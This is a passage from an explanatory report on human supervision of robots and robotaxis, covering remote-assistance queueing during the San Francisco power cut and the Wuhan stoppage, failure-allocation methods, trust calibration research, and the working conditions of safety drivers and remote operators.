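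Participants agreed only modestly about which actions drew their attention, although those who watched the same setting agreed more. Zhou and colleagues hope designers will eventually adapt robots' behaviour to the habits of a particular operator. Their evidence is preliminary, because participants watched different stretches of video and had to talk aloud to the robots, which may have affected where they looked. The experiment also measured only where people looked, not whether they caught failures.

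### Seventy agents and 3,000 cars

When robots call for help, supervisors don't have to work out which one needs attention, and a group of on-call supervisors can share the calls. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for its 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent. It employs more agents than that to cover every shift, though some news reports gave 70 as the total employed. The 70 on duty also include the separate emergency team, so fewer may be free for routine questions.

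The company's cars gave over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, or at most about 1 minute 45 seconds per ride. If they are ever idle, they spend less than that on the average ride.

Waymo does not disclose how often its cars request help, so the rate used here is an assumption. Suppose all 3,000 cars are active and each makes one request an hour, which takes an agent one minute. Fifty requests then arrive each minute and occupy 50 agents on average. If the requests are independent, the usual queueing formula suggests that only about one in 200 has to wait, because in a large group of agents somebody is nearly always free.

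Now suppose each car needs help three times as often. At first, 150 requests arrive each minute and the agents answer 70, so the queue grows by 80 cars a minute. A car makes no new requests while it waits for an answer, so the queue grows more slowly as more cars stop. After ten minutes about 600 cars are waiting, instead of the 800 there would be if requests kept arriving at the initial rate.

The queue stops growing when more than half the fleet has stopped and only 1,400 cars are still moving. At three requests an hour each, the moving cars generate 70 requests a minute, which is as many as the agents can answer. Agents are helping 70 of the 1,600 stopped cars, and the other 1,530 wait about 22 minutes each.

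Once each car goes back to one request an hour, the agents still need about 45 minutes to clear the queue. Answering the surge promptly would have taken more than 150 agents, over twice as many as were on duty, and most of them would have been idle on an ordinary day.

Chance alone would almost never produce such a surge. With 3,000 independent cars, the number of requests in a minute would usually stay within about 15 of the average of 50. Something has to affect many cars at once, such as a storm, a software update or a power cut.

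### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask an agent to confirm that they should proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests for confirmation came at once that a backlog formed and delayed the answers.

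Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that some signals had failed by noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m. it began returning some cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above their usual volume, and some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for an answer. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park or recall the cars.

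Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That is nearly two stops per car, though some accounts misreported the total as more than 1,500 stalled cars. The total also includes stops caused by ordinary traffic or by congestion from the power cut, so it overstates the number of cars waiting for an agent. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the others, and *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (KQED, 2026) reports Waymo's figure of 62 retrievals.

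The city's emergency dispatchers also had to wait on the phone. According to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), they called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, probably most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

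Reports were most frequent between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Suspending service prevents new trips, but the questions already in the queue still need answers, and cars returning to a depot may meet more dark traffic signals on the way. SFMTA acknowledges that the effect of the stranded cars is hard to separate from that of the power cut.

Outside experts first suspected a different cause. They thought the blackout might have interrupted mobile phone service and cut the cars off from the remote agents, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* later stated as fact that the cars had lost contact when the 5G network failed. Waymo's filing mentions only the surge in requests.

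The high share of cars that drove on without a recovery crew fits Waymo's account better, since a car that needed an answer could not have received one without a connection. It does not rule out the other explanation, because connections may have come back and the figures are Waymo's own. Some cars may have lost their connection while others waited in the queue.

Phil Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's explanation partly supports him. The company had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was young, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Under the earlier rule for when to call, the harm from an interruption is small when one car sends a request and much larger when hundreds do, because each request delays all the others. A car whose software accounts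 only for its own situation will therefore call too often in a crisis.

Most of Waymo's remedies reduce the number of questions its cars send to staff. The company can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer questions. A sudden increase in questions about dark traffic signals also triggers an internal alert so that staff can act sooner. At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo manager said the company could add agents to match demand. KQED reported that another manager could not say how many extra staff the company had hired for surges. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo also declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars.

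A remedy for power cuts may not help with other surges. Missy Cummings, who devised the wait-time correction with Mitchell, wants the federal government to ensure companies have backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Gridlock involving Waymo cars returned during the 4 July celebrations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026). It is unclear from the report whether a shortage of agents contributed.

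### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on the roads of Wuhan, in central China. Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026). According to Internet Info Agency (2026), some of the cars stood in the main lanes of an expressway for more than 30 minutes, other vehicles collided behind them, and passengers could not reach customer service for long periods. Financial News (2026) reports that passengers could open the doors, but many thought it too dangerous to step into moving traffic. Police said that everyone got out safely and nobody was hurt.

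The early evidence suggests that a shortage of helpers was not the cause. Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that an automated message in one car attributed the problem to a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a communication failure was the likely cause. Industry observers cited in ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026) suggested that the cars had entered a minimal risk condition. Both explanations could be right, since a car might be programmed to stop when it loses its connection. But they were guesses within days of the event, and the official investigation was still under way when the cars returned to service the next morning.

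The distinction matters to anyone deciding how many supervisors to employ:

| Possible cause | Would more remote agents help? | San Francisco | Wuhan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many requests at once | Yes | Waymo's main explanation | No sign of it in early reports |
| Lost connection | No | Outside experts suspected it | Outside experts suspected it |
| Fault in shared software or servers | Only if agents can still move the cars | Koopman saw no sign of one in the cars | Police cited a "system failure" |
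| Congestion | Only a little | Waymo says it added to the stops | No sign of it as the original cause |

If the Wuhan cars had lost their connection, no number of remote agents could have moved them. More phone staff could still have told passengers what to do, and more street crews could have cleared the lanes sooner. A company planning for such an event therefore needs phone staff and street crews as well as remote agents, and cars that can leave a fast lane without remote advice.

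### Choosing who takes which failure

The next free supervisor is not always the right one to handle a failure. A remote supervisor cannot lift a box off the floor, while a worker beside the robot can but has other work to do. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (Genua, Boguslavskii and Li, 2026) presents a method called ARFA that divides failures between the two.

ARFA rates each failure by the physical ability and the thinking it demands and by its urgency. It estimates each person's physical ability, cognitive ability and responsiveness as a range between 0 and 1, which starts at its widest and narrows with experience. A person scores 1 on a requirement below their range, 0 on one above it, and something in between on one within it. If ARFA places someone's cognitive ability between 0.4 and 0.8, a failure that requires 0.5 gives them a score of 0.75. The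 average of the three scores is the person's overall capability for that failure, and ARFA then calculates

expected reward = capability × (reward − cost).

ARFA assigns each failure to the person with the highest score. Scores are higher for urgent failures and for people who have resolved past failures quickly. A person's score falls as their share of all recovery time so far grows, so someone who has done most of the work is less likely to get the next job. After each assignment, ARFA checks whether the person finished within a time limit, which is shorter for urgent failures, and adjusts its estimates.

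The invented example below compares an on-site worker, who has averaged 30 seconds per failure, with a remote supervisor, who has averaged 65. The worker's capability is 1 and the supervisor's is 0.6, and each has done half the work so far.

| Urgency of the failure | On-site worker | Remote supervisor | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.11 | On-site worker |
| 0.2 | −0.22 | −0.17 | Remote supervisor |

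The second row shows that the formula can favor the less capable person when a failure is not urgent. The cost can then exceed the reward, and multiplying the negative difference by a higher capability makes it more negative. This may do no harm if it keeps the on-site worker free for urgent failures, but the formula alone could also assign the remote supervisor a failure that requires lifting an object. A working system should have a separate rule to prevent that.

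Genua and colleagues tested ARFA with 20 people, who worked in pairs, one on site and one remote. A nursing robot collected medicines from shelves while both people solved small Sudoku puzzles. Occasionally the robot simulated a failure, such as a missed grasp or a medicine hidden behind another object, and called one of them. The researchers compared ARFA with choosing a person at random.

| | Random choice | ARFA |
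|---|---|---|
| Total time the robot spent waiting for a solution (seconds) | 313 | 258 |
| Time to complete the whole task (seconds) | 633 | 572 |
| Failures resolved within the time limit | 69% | 85% |
| The same, remote supervisors only | 40.5% | 55% |
| Difference in recovery time between the two people (seconds) | 132 | 34 |
| Sudoku puzzles solved per minute | 1.38 | 1.37 |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant. The robot finished sooner, and the two people shared the recovery work more evenly without falling behind on their puzzles.

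Random choice is an easy method to beat, though. On-site workers resolved at least 99% of their failures in time under both methods, so a simple rule that gave them every urgent or physical job might have done nearly as well as ARFA. The experiment did not test such a rule. ARFA also ignores fatigue and assumes that every failure belongs to a known type. The researchers have not yet tried it with larger teams.

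Even when each failure has been assigned to a person, someone still has to decide which to handle first. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for Stanford CIS, noticed that some of the stranded cars in San Francisco were blocking others. An agent who answers the car that has waited longest may achieve nothing if another stopped car is in front of it. The agents would have to consider the cars together and free them in an order that lets each one move. According to SFCTA, Waymo has since told the city that it is creating a form of triage for operational problems. This may help if it takes into account where the cars are as well as how urgently each one needs an answer.

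## How far should the supervisor trust the robot?

Neither an agent who backs up 43 cars nor a warehouse supervisor with 20 robots can check what every machine is doing, so they have to leave most of them alone and choose which ones to look at. They will choose badly if their trust in a robot does not match what it can do.

Trust calibration is researchers' term for how well a person's trust in automation matches what the automation can do. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe trust as an attitude, the belief that a person or machine will help you reach your goals when you are uncertain and have something to lose. A supervisor's attitude affects the warehouse only through what the supervisor does, so in practice calibration is how well the supervisor's reliance on a robot matches its reliability in a given situation.

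Lee and See call the two kinds of mismatch misuse and disuse, terms they take from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse means relying on automation beyond its limits, usually without realising it. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse means rejecting automation that would have done the job, as some paper mill operators did with their automatic controllers. A supervisor misuses a picking robot by leaving it alone with boxes it cannot grip, which automation complacency can cause. Disuse is stepping in on picks the robot would have completed, much as novices in the tunnel study sent waypoints before the robot had a chance to free itself.

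Trust that is calibrated on average can still have poor resolution, which is Lee and See's term for trust that barely changes with large differences in capability. For example, a supervisor might rate their trust in a robot at eight out of ten whether it succeeds 99% or 70% of the time. Trust can also lack specificity. A supervisor with highly specific trust might trust a robot's arm but not its camera, or trust both until sunlight comes through the loading door.

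### What people say, expect and do

A supervisor may rate her trust in the robot at six out of seven, which expresses an attitude. She may also predict that it will unload seven of the next ten boxes in glossy film, which is an expectation. If she then spends the afternoon at another machine without checking any of those boxes, she is relying on the robot.

A supervisor's reliance on a robot can differ from her trust in it. Lee and See point out that workload, situation awareness and self-confidence also affect whether people rely on automation, and that a person may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. A supervisor dealing with three stopped robots relies on the fourth, whether or not she trusts it. If her manager requires hourly checks, she will check even a robot she trusts completely.

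Many experiments measure trust only as an attitude, with a questionnaire at the end of the session. *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) also tracked trust while people worked with an autonomous robot whose reliability dropped during the run. When the drop came early, people lost trust at the time, but the final questionnaire did not show the loss. Trust also showed inertia, lagging behind changes in the robot's performance.

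Suppose a robot fails two minutes into a ten-minute run. The operator's trust falls from six to three, and she drives the robot by hand for four minutes before gradually returning control to it. By the end her trust is back at six, so she writes six on the questionnaire. Someone reading only that answer would conclude that the failure had no effect, although she took over for 40% of the run. An accurate answer can therefore miss a change in behaviour.

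Behaviour can also change without any change in trust. Desai and colleagues found that feedback about the robot's confidence changed how people divided control with the robot, independently of how much they trusted it. A designer who tested such a display only with a trust questionnaire might miss this effect and discard the display.

Trust ratings depend partly on the person giving them. *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012) found that participants tied their trust more strongly to their own actions than to the robot's performance. The research team's project summary, published on Grantome, adds that reducing an operator's situation awareness increased trust in the robot. A supervisor may therefore give a high rating because they have seen too little to be worried.

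More frequent ratings help show when trust changes. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024), Dekarske, Bales and colleagues had 65 people command a remote arm that moved cargo in a simulated space station. The arm's performance varied from trial to trial. Participants could move a trust slider whenever they liked, and the researchers modelled what prompted them to move it. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (2025), the task paused every 45 seconds for a rating, or eight times in a six-minute trial. Interrupting a working supervisor that often would be impractical. An employer can instead record how often supervisors open a robot's camera image and how often they override the robot. To measure what supervisors expect of the robot, the employer could ask them to predict the outcomes of its next ten difficult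 picks and compare the predictions with the results.

People's reliance on a robot also needs interpretation, as a well-known experiment shows. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide each participant in an ordinary navigation task. They then set off alarms and released artificial smoke, and the robot offered to lead the way out. All 26 participants followed it, although half had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

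The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered for why participants followed the robot. Participants may have known they were in no danger, followed out of politeness, or thought the experiment required it. They were also young university students, who may trust technology more than most people. In follow-up tests, only an error by the robot during the emergency itself persuaded people not to follow it. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

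Earlier simulated versions of the task had given the opposite result. Robinette and Wagner (2015), in *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, varied how well a robot guided people in one round and measured their trust in a second. A single failure caused a significant loss of trust. The alarm and smoke, or the presence of a physical robot, may explain the difference, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to say which. Unlike a supervisor, an evacuee also has no duty to correct the robot. Even so, half the participants in the physical experiment had recent evidence of the robot's poor performance and did not act on it under pressure, which is worrying for supervisors.

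### A lopsided view of the robot's work

Supervision by exception gives people poor evidence about the robot. A supervisor who watches it work sees many successes and very few failures, and is likely to overestimate how well it handles difficult boxes. An on-call supervisor mostly sees cases where the robot needed help and may never see the thousands of picks in between, so they may underestimate how well it handles easy ones.

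An official reliability figure does not necessarily correct either impression. Suppose the depalletising robot succeeds in 99% of ordinary picks and in 70% of picks with reflective packaging, and that one pick in 20 is reflective. Its overall success rate is

0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 70% = 97.55%.

| Type of pick | Picks | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 950 | 9.5 | 1% |
| Reflective | 50 | 15 | 30% |
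| All | 1,000 | 24.5 | 2.45% |

Checking every pick would be a poor use of the supervisor's time, because only about one in 41 fails. Trusting the robot equally on every pick isn't justified either, because reflective packaging accounts for 5% of the picks and 61% of the failures. If the supervisor checked only the reflective picks, nearly one check in three would find a failure.

Relying on the average can lead to bad decisions by the robot as well as the person. Under the earlier decision rule, a robot with a helpful supervisor and a long delay at stake should call when its chance of failure is above 7%. If it used its average failure rate of 2.45% for every box, it would never call. If it used the rate for each type of packaging, it would call for every reflective box and no others.

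The average also changes with the mix of boxes, even if the robot stays the same. If a supplier switches to glossy film and half the boxes become reflective, overall success falls to 84.5%. A supervisor who sees only that figure may conclude that the robot has become worse at handling every kind of box and start checking ordinary ones, which it handles as well as before.

Supervisors could learn the difference from experience, but this takes longer than most people would expect. If the robot succeeds on 70% of reflective boxes, about one new supervisor in six will see it pick the first five without a failure, even though these boxes cause most of the failures. To be reasonably sure that the failure rate for a type of box is below 1%, a supervisor needs to see about 300 picks of that type without a failure. If one box in 20 is reflective, seeing 300 reflective picks would take about 6,000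 picks in total.

These calculations assume constant failure rates. New software, a worn gripper or winter light through a skylight can change them while the supervisor is still learning. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) reports that people find such changes hard to notice and interpret.

Lee and See describe an experiment that gives a reason to be cautious about hiring suspicious people for this work. Participants completed a questionnaire about their tendency towards complacency, then monitored automation of constant reliability. Those with high scores caught 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for those with low scores. Lee and See suggest that people who trust readily may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, but they offer this as a possibility for further research.

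### How trust grows, falls and recovers

Trust in a reliable robot tends to grow gradually, and one malfunction can undo weeks of that growth. In *The Development of Overtrust* (2021), participants imagined leaving a pet with a feeding robot during a 28-day jungle trip. They rated their trust from 0 to 10 before the trip and after each week.

| Point in the trip | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Before departure | 5.0 |
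| After week 1 | 7.2 |
| After week 2 | 7.5 |
| After week 3 | 7.8 |
| After week 4, when the robot malfunctioned | 3.4 |

Trust rose by 2.8 points over three good weeks, mostly in the first. The malfunction then lowered it by 4.4 points, to well below its starting level. That drop could be excessive for a minor fault or fully justified if a pet has gone hungry, so the ratings alone do not show whether participants' trust became better calibrated. The researchers also recorded how often participants called to check on the robot, which comes closer to measuring reliance.

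The pattern is weaker in a car. In one experiment in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026), 22 people made five drives. Their trust rose slightly during each of the first four drives and fell a little in the breaks between them. It was significantly higher before the fourth and fifth drives than before the first. The system failed in the fifth drive, and average trust fell. Drivers were most trusting just before the failure, which is what we would expect if people learn from a run of successes.

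*Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* (2021) compared a robot that was consistently reliable with one that was consistently unreliable. Participants worked with the robot on a series of batteries with rusty screws and rated their trust after each battery. Trust in the reliable robot started fairly high, at 5.22, and rose significantly over the series, though most increases from one rating to the next were too small to be significant. Trust in the unreliable robot fell significantly at most ratings. Supervisors may therefore need much more evidence to regain confidence in a robot than to lose it.

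Trust in a robot can rise after it fails. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* (2025), trust fell after a block of trials without errors and rose after participants had experienced failures. The researchers had not expected this. Participants may have started with high hopes and been disappointed by a robot that simply worked, or they may have found the failures less serious than they had feared. These explanations are guesses, but the result is a good reason not to assume how much failures will change trust, or even in which direction.

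Once trust has fallen, designers can try to repair it. *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2016) compared three kinds of message from a robot in a simulated office evacuation: an apology for its mistake, a promise to do better, and additional reasons to trust it. Each could restore people's willingness to follow the robot if it came when the robot was asking them to trust it again, but none worked immediately after the mistake.

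For the depalletising robot, this suggests showing the message with the next reflective box instead of after the dropped one. The supervisor has a decision to make when the next box arrives, and may have forgotten an earlier message after an hour of other work.

An apology contains no information about the next pick. If the robot still fails on 30% of reflective boxes, an apology that restores the supervisor's trust makes that trust less accurate. A promise to improve is worse, because it suggests that something has changed. In the picking example, a robot that apologised after each reflective failure would do so 15 times per 1,000 picks, and a promise to improve would soon be plainly false. A repair message is justified when engineers have fixed the fault and the supervisor is still checking every box. A message such as "New camera filter fitted on Tuesday; 194 of the last 200 reflective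 picks succeeded" gives the supervisor a reason to stop checking them all.

The cause of the failure also matters. *I Don't Believe You* (2019) found that the outcome of trust repair depended on how the robot's trust violation was framed and which repair strategy was used. Most of this research concerds a single failure, but a working robot may fail repeatedly. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) examined repeated failures and concluded that people's view of a robot depends on the type and sequence of its failures and on whether it seems aware of them. That awareness helps a supervisor only if the robot identifies its failures accurately.

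### Giving the supervisor better grounds for judgement

The most direct way to calibrate the supervisor's trust is to display the robot's confidence. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, online participants guided a robot across a grid and could switch between driving it themselves and letting it drive. Some saw the robot's estimate of its own proficiency before the task began. The researchers measured trust partly by how much control people gave the robot, which is a measure of reliance. Seeing the estimate brought reliance closer to the robot's real proficiency and improved performance, but raised self-reported trust only slightly.

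In a thesis at Arizona State University, Wolff found almost the reverse. Participants in a simulated search-and-rescue task received confidence information from the robot in one of their two missions. They reported higher trust when they had it, but it had no clear relationship with how far they relied on the robot. The difference may be because the grid task was much simpler, or because its report came before people had to decide anything. Displays also take effort to read. Desai's team found that status feedback could improve trust but increased the operator's workload.

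A confidence display is only as useful as the estimate behind it. If the robot displays 97% for every box, that figure may be right on average but hide a lower success rate on reflective boxes. The display can also encourage misuse when the robot reports high confidence but is wrong, because the number gives the supervisor a reason to stop watching.

Explaining the robot's limits has the different advantage of helping the supervisor predict new kinds of failure. Lee and See argue that trust in automation is fragile when it is based only on what the automation has done, only on how it works, or only on what its designers intended it for. A supervisor who has seen the robot fail on glossy film knows to watch for glossy film. If someone explains that the camera finds the edges of boxes by contrast and that reflections create false edges, the supervisor can also predict trouble with clear plastic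 trays that the robot has never handled.

But an explanation can make people rely on a robot more without helping them judge it. This is likely when the explanation sounds equally convincing whether the robot is right or wrong, or when the supervisor has nothing to check it against. In a made-up example, a robot proposes a grip for each of 100 awkward boxes and gets 90 right, and a supervisor accepts or changes each proposal.

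| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proposals accepted (out of 90) | 76 | 88 |
| Wrong proposals accepted (out of 10) | 4 | 9 |
| Correct decisions in total (out of 100) | 82 | 89 |

With explanations, the supervisor makes more correct decisions in total, but only because they accept nearly everything that a mostly correct robot proposes. They now catch one wrong proposal instead of six, and catching wrong proposals was the reason for employing a supervisor. To test an explanation properly, researchers have to count how often the supervisor accepts correct proposals and, separately, how often they accept wrong ones. A useful explanation increases the first and reduces the second. Marking the intended grip on the camera image is more likely to do this than a sentence about the robot's reasoning, because the supervisor can see whether the mark lies across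 a fold.

Training on failures gives supervisors experience that the job provides too slowly. A supervisor would have to watch about 1,000 picks at work to see 50 that involve reflective boxes, but a trainer can present those 50 in a morning. The trainee would probably see about 15 failures, enough to learn that the robot has trouble with these boxes. However, a trainee who has watched a robot fail on 30% of its picks may think that rate is typical and step in far too often on the floor, so the trainer has to say how common reflective boxes are and include plenty of ordinary ones.

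Reporting reliability by condition may be the easiest improvement for a warehouse with decent records. "Ordinary boxes 99%, reflective boxes 70%" takes no longer to read than "97.55%", and it lets the supervisor see which boxes to watch. The report should include the number of picks behind each figure. If the robot succeeds on 35 of 50 reflective boxes, its measured rate is 70%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 83%. With the same measured rate over 500 picks, the range narrows to about 66% to 74%.

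Dividing the records more finely makes each figure more relevant but less certain. A category such as "reflective, crushed, bottom layer, night shift" may describe the next box perfectly but include only three earlier picks. The supervisor must also be able to recognise the conditions that define a category before the robot acts. Gloss is visible in a camera image, but the slight porosity that makes some cardboard harder to grip by suction may not be.

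These methods work best together. Records broken down by condition show where the robot fails, an explanation helps the supervisor apply that knowledge to unfamiliar boxes, and training lets the supervisor practice using both. The confidence display can then be used mainly to flag individual picks that the records give no reason to doubt.

### Why better alerts did not change trust scores

In the Spot experiment, the learned alerts improved performance but did not significantly change participants' trust in the robot. Jiang and colleagues measured trust with a standard questionnaire after each session. The average was 3.35 without alerts, 3.73 with fixed-threshold alerts and 3.48 with learned alerts (*p* = .331).

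The scores varied widely between participants, with standard deviations of about 0.9, so a study of 20 people could easily miss a real difference of a quarter of a point. Participants also barely agreed on which condition deserved the most trust. Their agreement about the order was 0.06 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

Jiang and colleagues suggest that fixed-threshold alerts scored slightly higher because they were consistent and matched obvious signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping. This is plausible, since participants said they mainly judged when to intervene from visible behaviour, and a supervisor can easily confirm that a robot has stopped. A learned alert may arrive while the robot still seems to be working, and if the supervisor's help prevents the problem, nobody sees what the alert was warning about. This could also explain why participants rated the two kinds of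 alert almost equally useful, at 5.21 and 5.29. However, the differences are so small that they may be due to chance.

A more basic reason is that the robot used the same navigation software in every session and navigated no better in one than in another. The alerts changed only when participants turned their attention to it, so a well-calibrated person could reasonably have given the robot the same score all three times. A questionnaire about the robot might not detect a change in trust in the alerts. Someone might think Spot navigates no better than before but feel safer looking away because it will alert them.

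The scores also came at the end of each ten-minute session, so they could have missed a loss and recovery of trust during the session, like the one Desai and colleagues found. Even a significant increase would have been hard to interpret, because higher trust is an improvement only if participants previously trusted the robot too little.

The share of alerts followed by help and progress is closer to what an employer needs to know, but it combines the effects of the alert's quality, the supervisor's response and the robot's recovery. A direct test of calibration would also examine the periods between alerts, comparing how often participants left the robot alone when it could make progress unaided and when it could not.

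## What is the job like for the person who does it?

People who supervise robots by exception are responsible for the work of a machine whose software they usually didn't help design. They may wait a long time for a problem and then have to deal with it immediately. Safety drivers, remote assistants and factory workers experience this very differently, so findings about one job may not hold for the others.

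### Four hours with little to do

Missy Cummings, who helped devise the wait-time correction, has also studied what people do when the machines they supervise require very little input. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) had volunteers supervise several simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. Software scheduled the vehicles' work, sometimes imperfectly, and required the volunteer's input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, which at the slowest rate meant about eight requests per session.

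Participants spent almost half the time distracted, and they became less able to stay focused on the task as the hours passed. The best performer spent most of the session attending to the vehicles, sometimes while doing something else. The second best scored only 1% lower, although he was distracted for almost a third of the session. He had developed a habit of checking back periodically, often enough to help when the software needed input.

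An employer might reasonably see no point in punishing every glance at a phone by a remote supervisor whose machines send alerts when they have problems and can wait a little for a response. But a safety driver who copied the second-best participant would be looking away for a third of the journey, with no alert to prompt them to look back.

### Safety drivers

Safety drivers sit in cars that are still under development, and employers usually recruit them for their experience of ordinary driving. Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 of them for *Work with AI and Work for AI*. The drivers described how they coped with defective software and gradually learned what the car could and could not do. Chu and colleagues concluded that these workers have to take on risks that build up earlier in the car's development, and that the job gives them limited room to develop themselves.

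The first conclusion follows from the order in which a car company works. If an engineer misjudges how the software will handle a junction, the mistake first becomes dangerous when a safety driver reaches that junction. The driver can report it, but someone else decides when to fix it and whether the test continues until then. Interviews with 26 people can't establish how common such experiences are, but official records exist for one kind of risk.

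### Injuries to robotaxi test drivers

In August 2026 TechCrunch reported on data from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American workplace safety regulator. According to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, the data include at least 24 injuries to test drivers at Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, in 2024 and 2025 when cars suddenly braked or swerved. Typical injuries were whiplash and sprains. In one case a Waymo car unexpectedly reversed, and its fast-turning steering wheel caught the driver's hand and bent it until he heard a crack. In another, a car braked so hard after detecting children in its path that the driver needed 175 days off work.

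Stopping for the children may well have been right. In other cases the car brakes for something its software has wrongly detected, and Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that this was still happening in July 2026 at almost any speed. Watching carefully gives little protection, because hard braking can injure the driver's neck before they have time to override it. Drivers also need to keep a hand close to the wheel to take over quickly, which can be dangerous when the wheel spins.

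These records are incomplete. American employers generally have to record an injury only if it requires more than first aid or leads to time off or lighter duties, so a driver who works through a sore neck may not appear. SlashGear points out that Zoox reports only injuries to employees, so its figures exclude passengers. Waymo's test drivers work for a contractor, Transdev, which reported 11 injuries in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. A search under Waymo's name alone could miss them. BGR also describes a driver in Phoenix who was off work for more than 150 days after a car braked for no known reason. This may or may not be the driver who was away for 175 days.

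Working out whether the job has become riskier also requires knowing how many hours drivers spent in the cars. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* reports that injuries rose significantly as the companies moved into new cities and drove more test miles, and some of Waymo's happened in service depots. If injuries doubled while drivers' hours in the cars tripled, injuries per hour would have fallen by a third.

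Crash data can miss injuries to these drivers, because a driver can suffer whiplash in a car that hits nothing. NHTSA began investigating Zoox after two of its modified Toyota Highlanders braked suddenly and other road users ran into the back of them. The investigation covered an estimated 500 vehicles and two reported injuries. Zoox issued a recall in 2025 and says it has fixed the defect. The drivers' complaints of July 2026 also concern Highlanders, but they do not prove that the fix failed, because hard braking can have more than one cause.

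### Running Japanese shop robots from Manila

Remote operators in the Philippines face different hazards. Telexistence, a Tokyo company, makes robot arms that restock drinks in convenience store refrigerators. A remote pilot takes over if the AI fails or finds an item out of place, according to the South China Morning Post's *Robot shelf-stackers replace human workers at FamilyMart stores in Japan*.

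The pilots work for another company, Astro Robotics. About 60 young men and women work in an office in Manila's financial district, according to a passage from the news site Rest of World quoted in Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines*. The company monitors robots in more than 300 shops around the clock. When a robot drops a can, an operator puts on a virtual-reality headset and uses joysticks to help recover it.

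Two summaries of the Rest of World report, Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan's robots as AI jobs move offshore* and Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs*, give further details of the job:

| Feature of the job | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| Robots per operator | Up to 50 |
| How often the robots need help | About 4% of the time |
| Interventions in an eight-hour shift | About 50 |
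| Length of an intervention | Up to 5 minutes |
| Pay per month | About US$250–315 |

Fifty interventions in eight hours is about one every ten minutes, the same as the busiest rate in the drone experiment. If each took the full five minutes, the operator would spend more than four hours of the shift steering robots. Holistic News says manual correction takes only a small part of the shift, so most interventions are probably much shorter.

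The figures are inconsistent if an operator backs up 50 robots throughout the shift. Fifty robots working for eight hours make 400 robot-hours, and 4% of that is 16 hours of trouble, twice the length of the shift. Fifty interventions of five minutes would be 4% of the working time of only 13 robots. Fifty robots may be a maximum that operators seldom reach, or the 4% may be a share of the robots' attempts instead of their time. In either case, the Manila office doesn't prove that one person can comfortably back up 50 robots.

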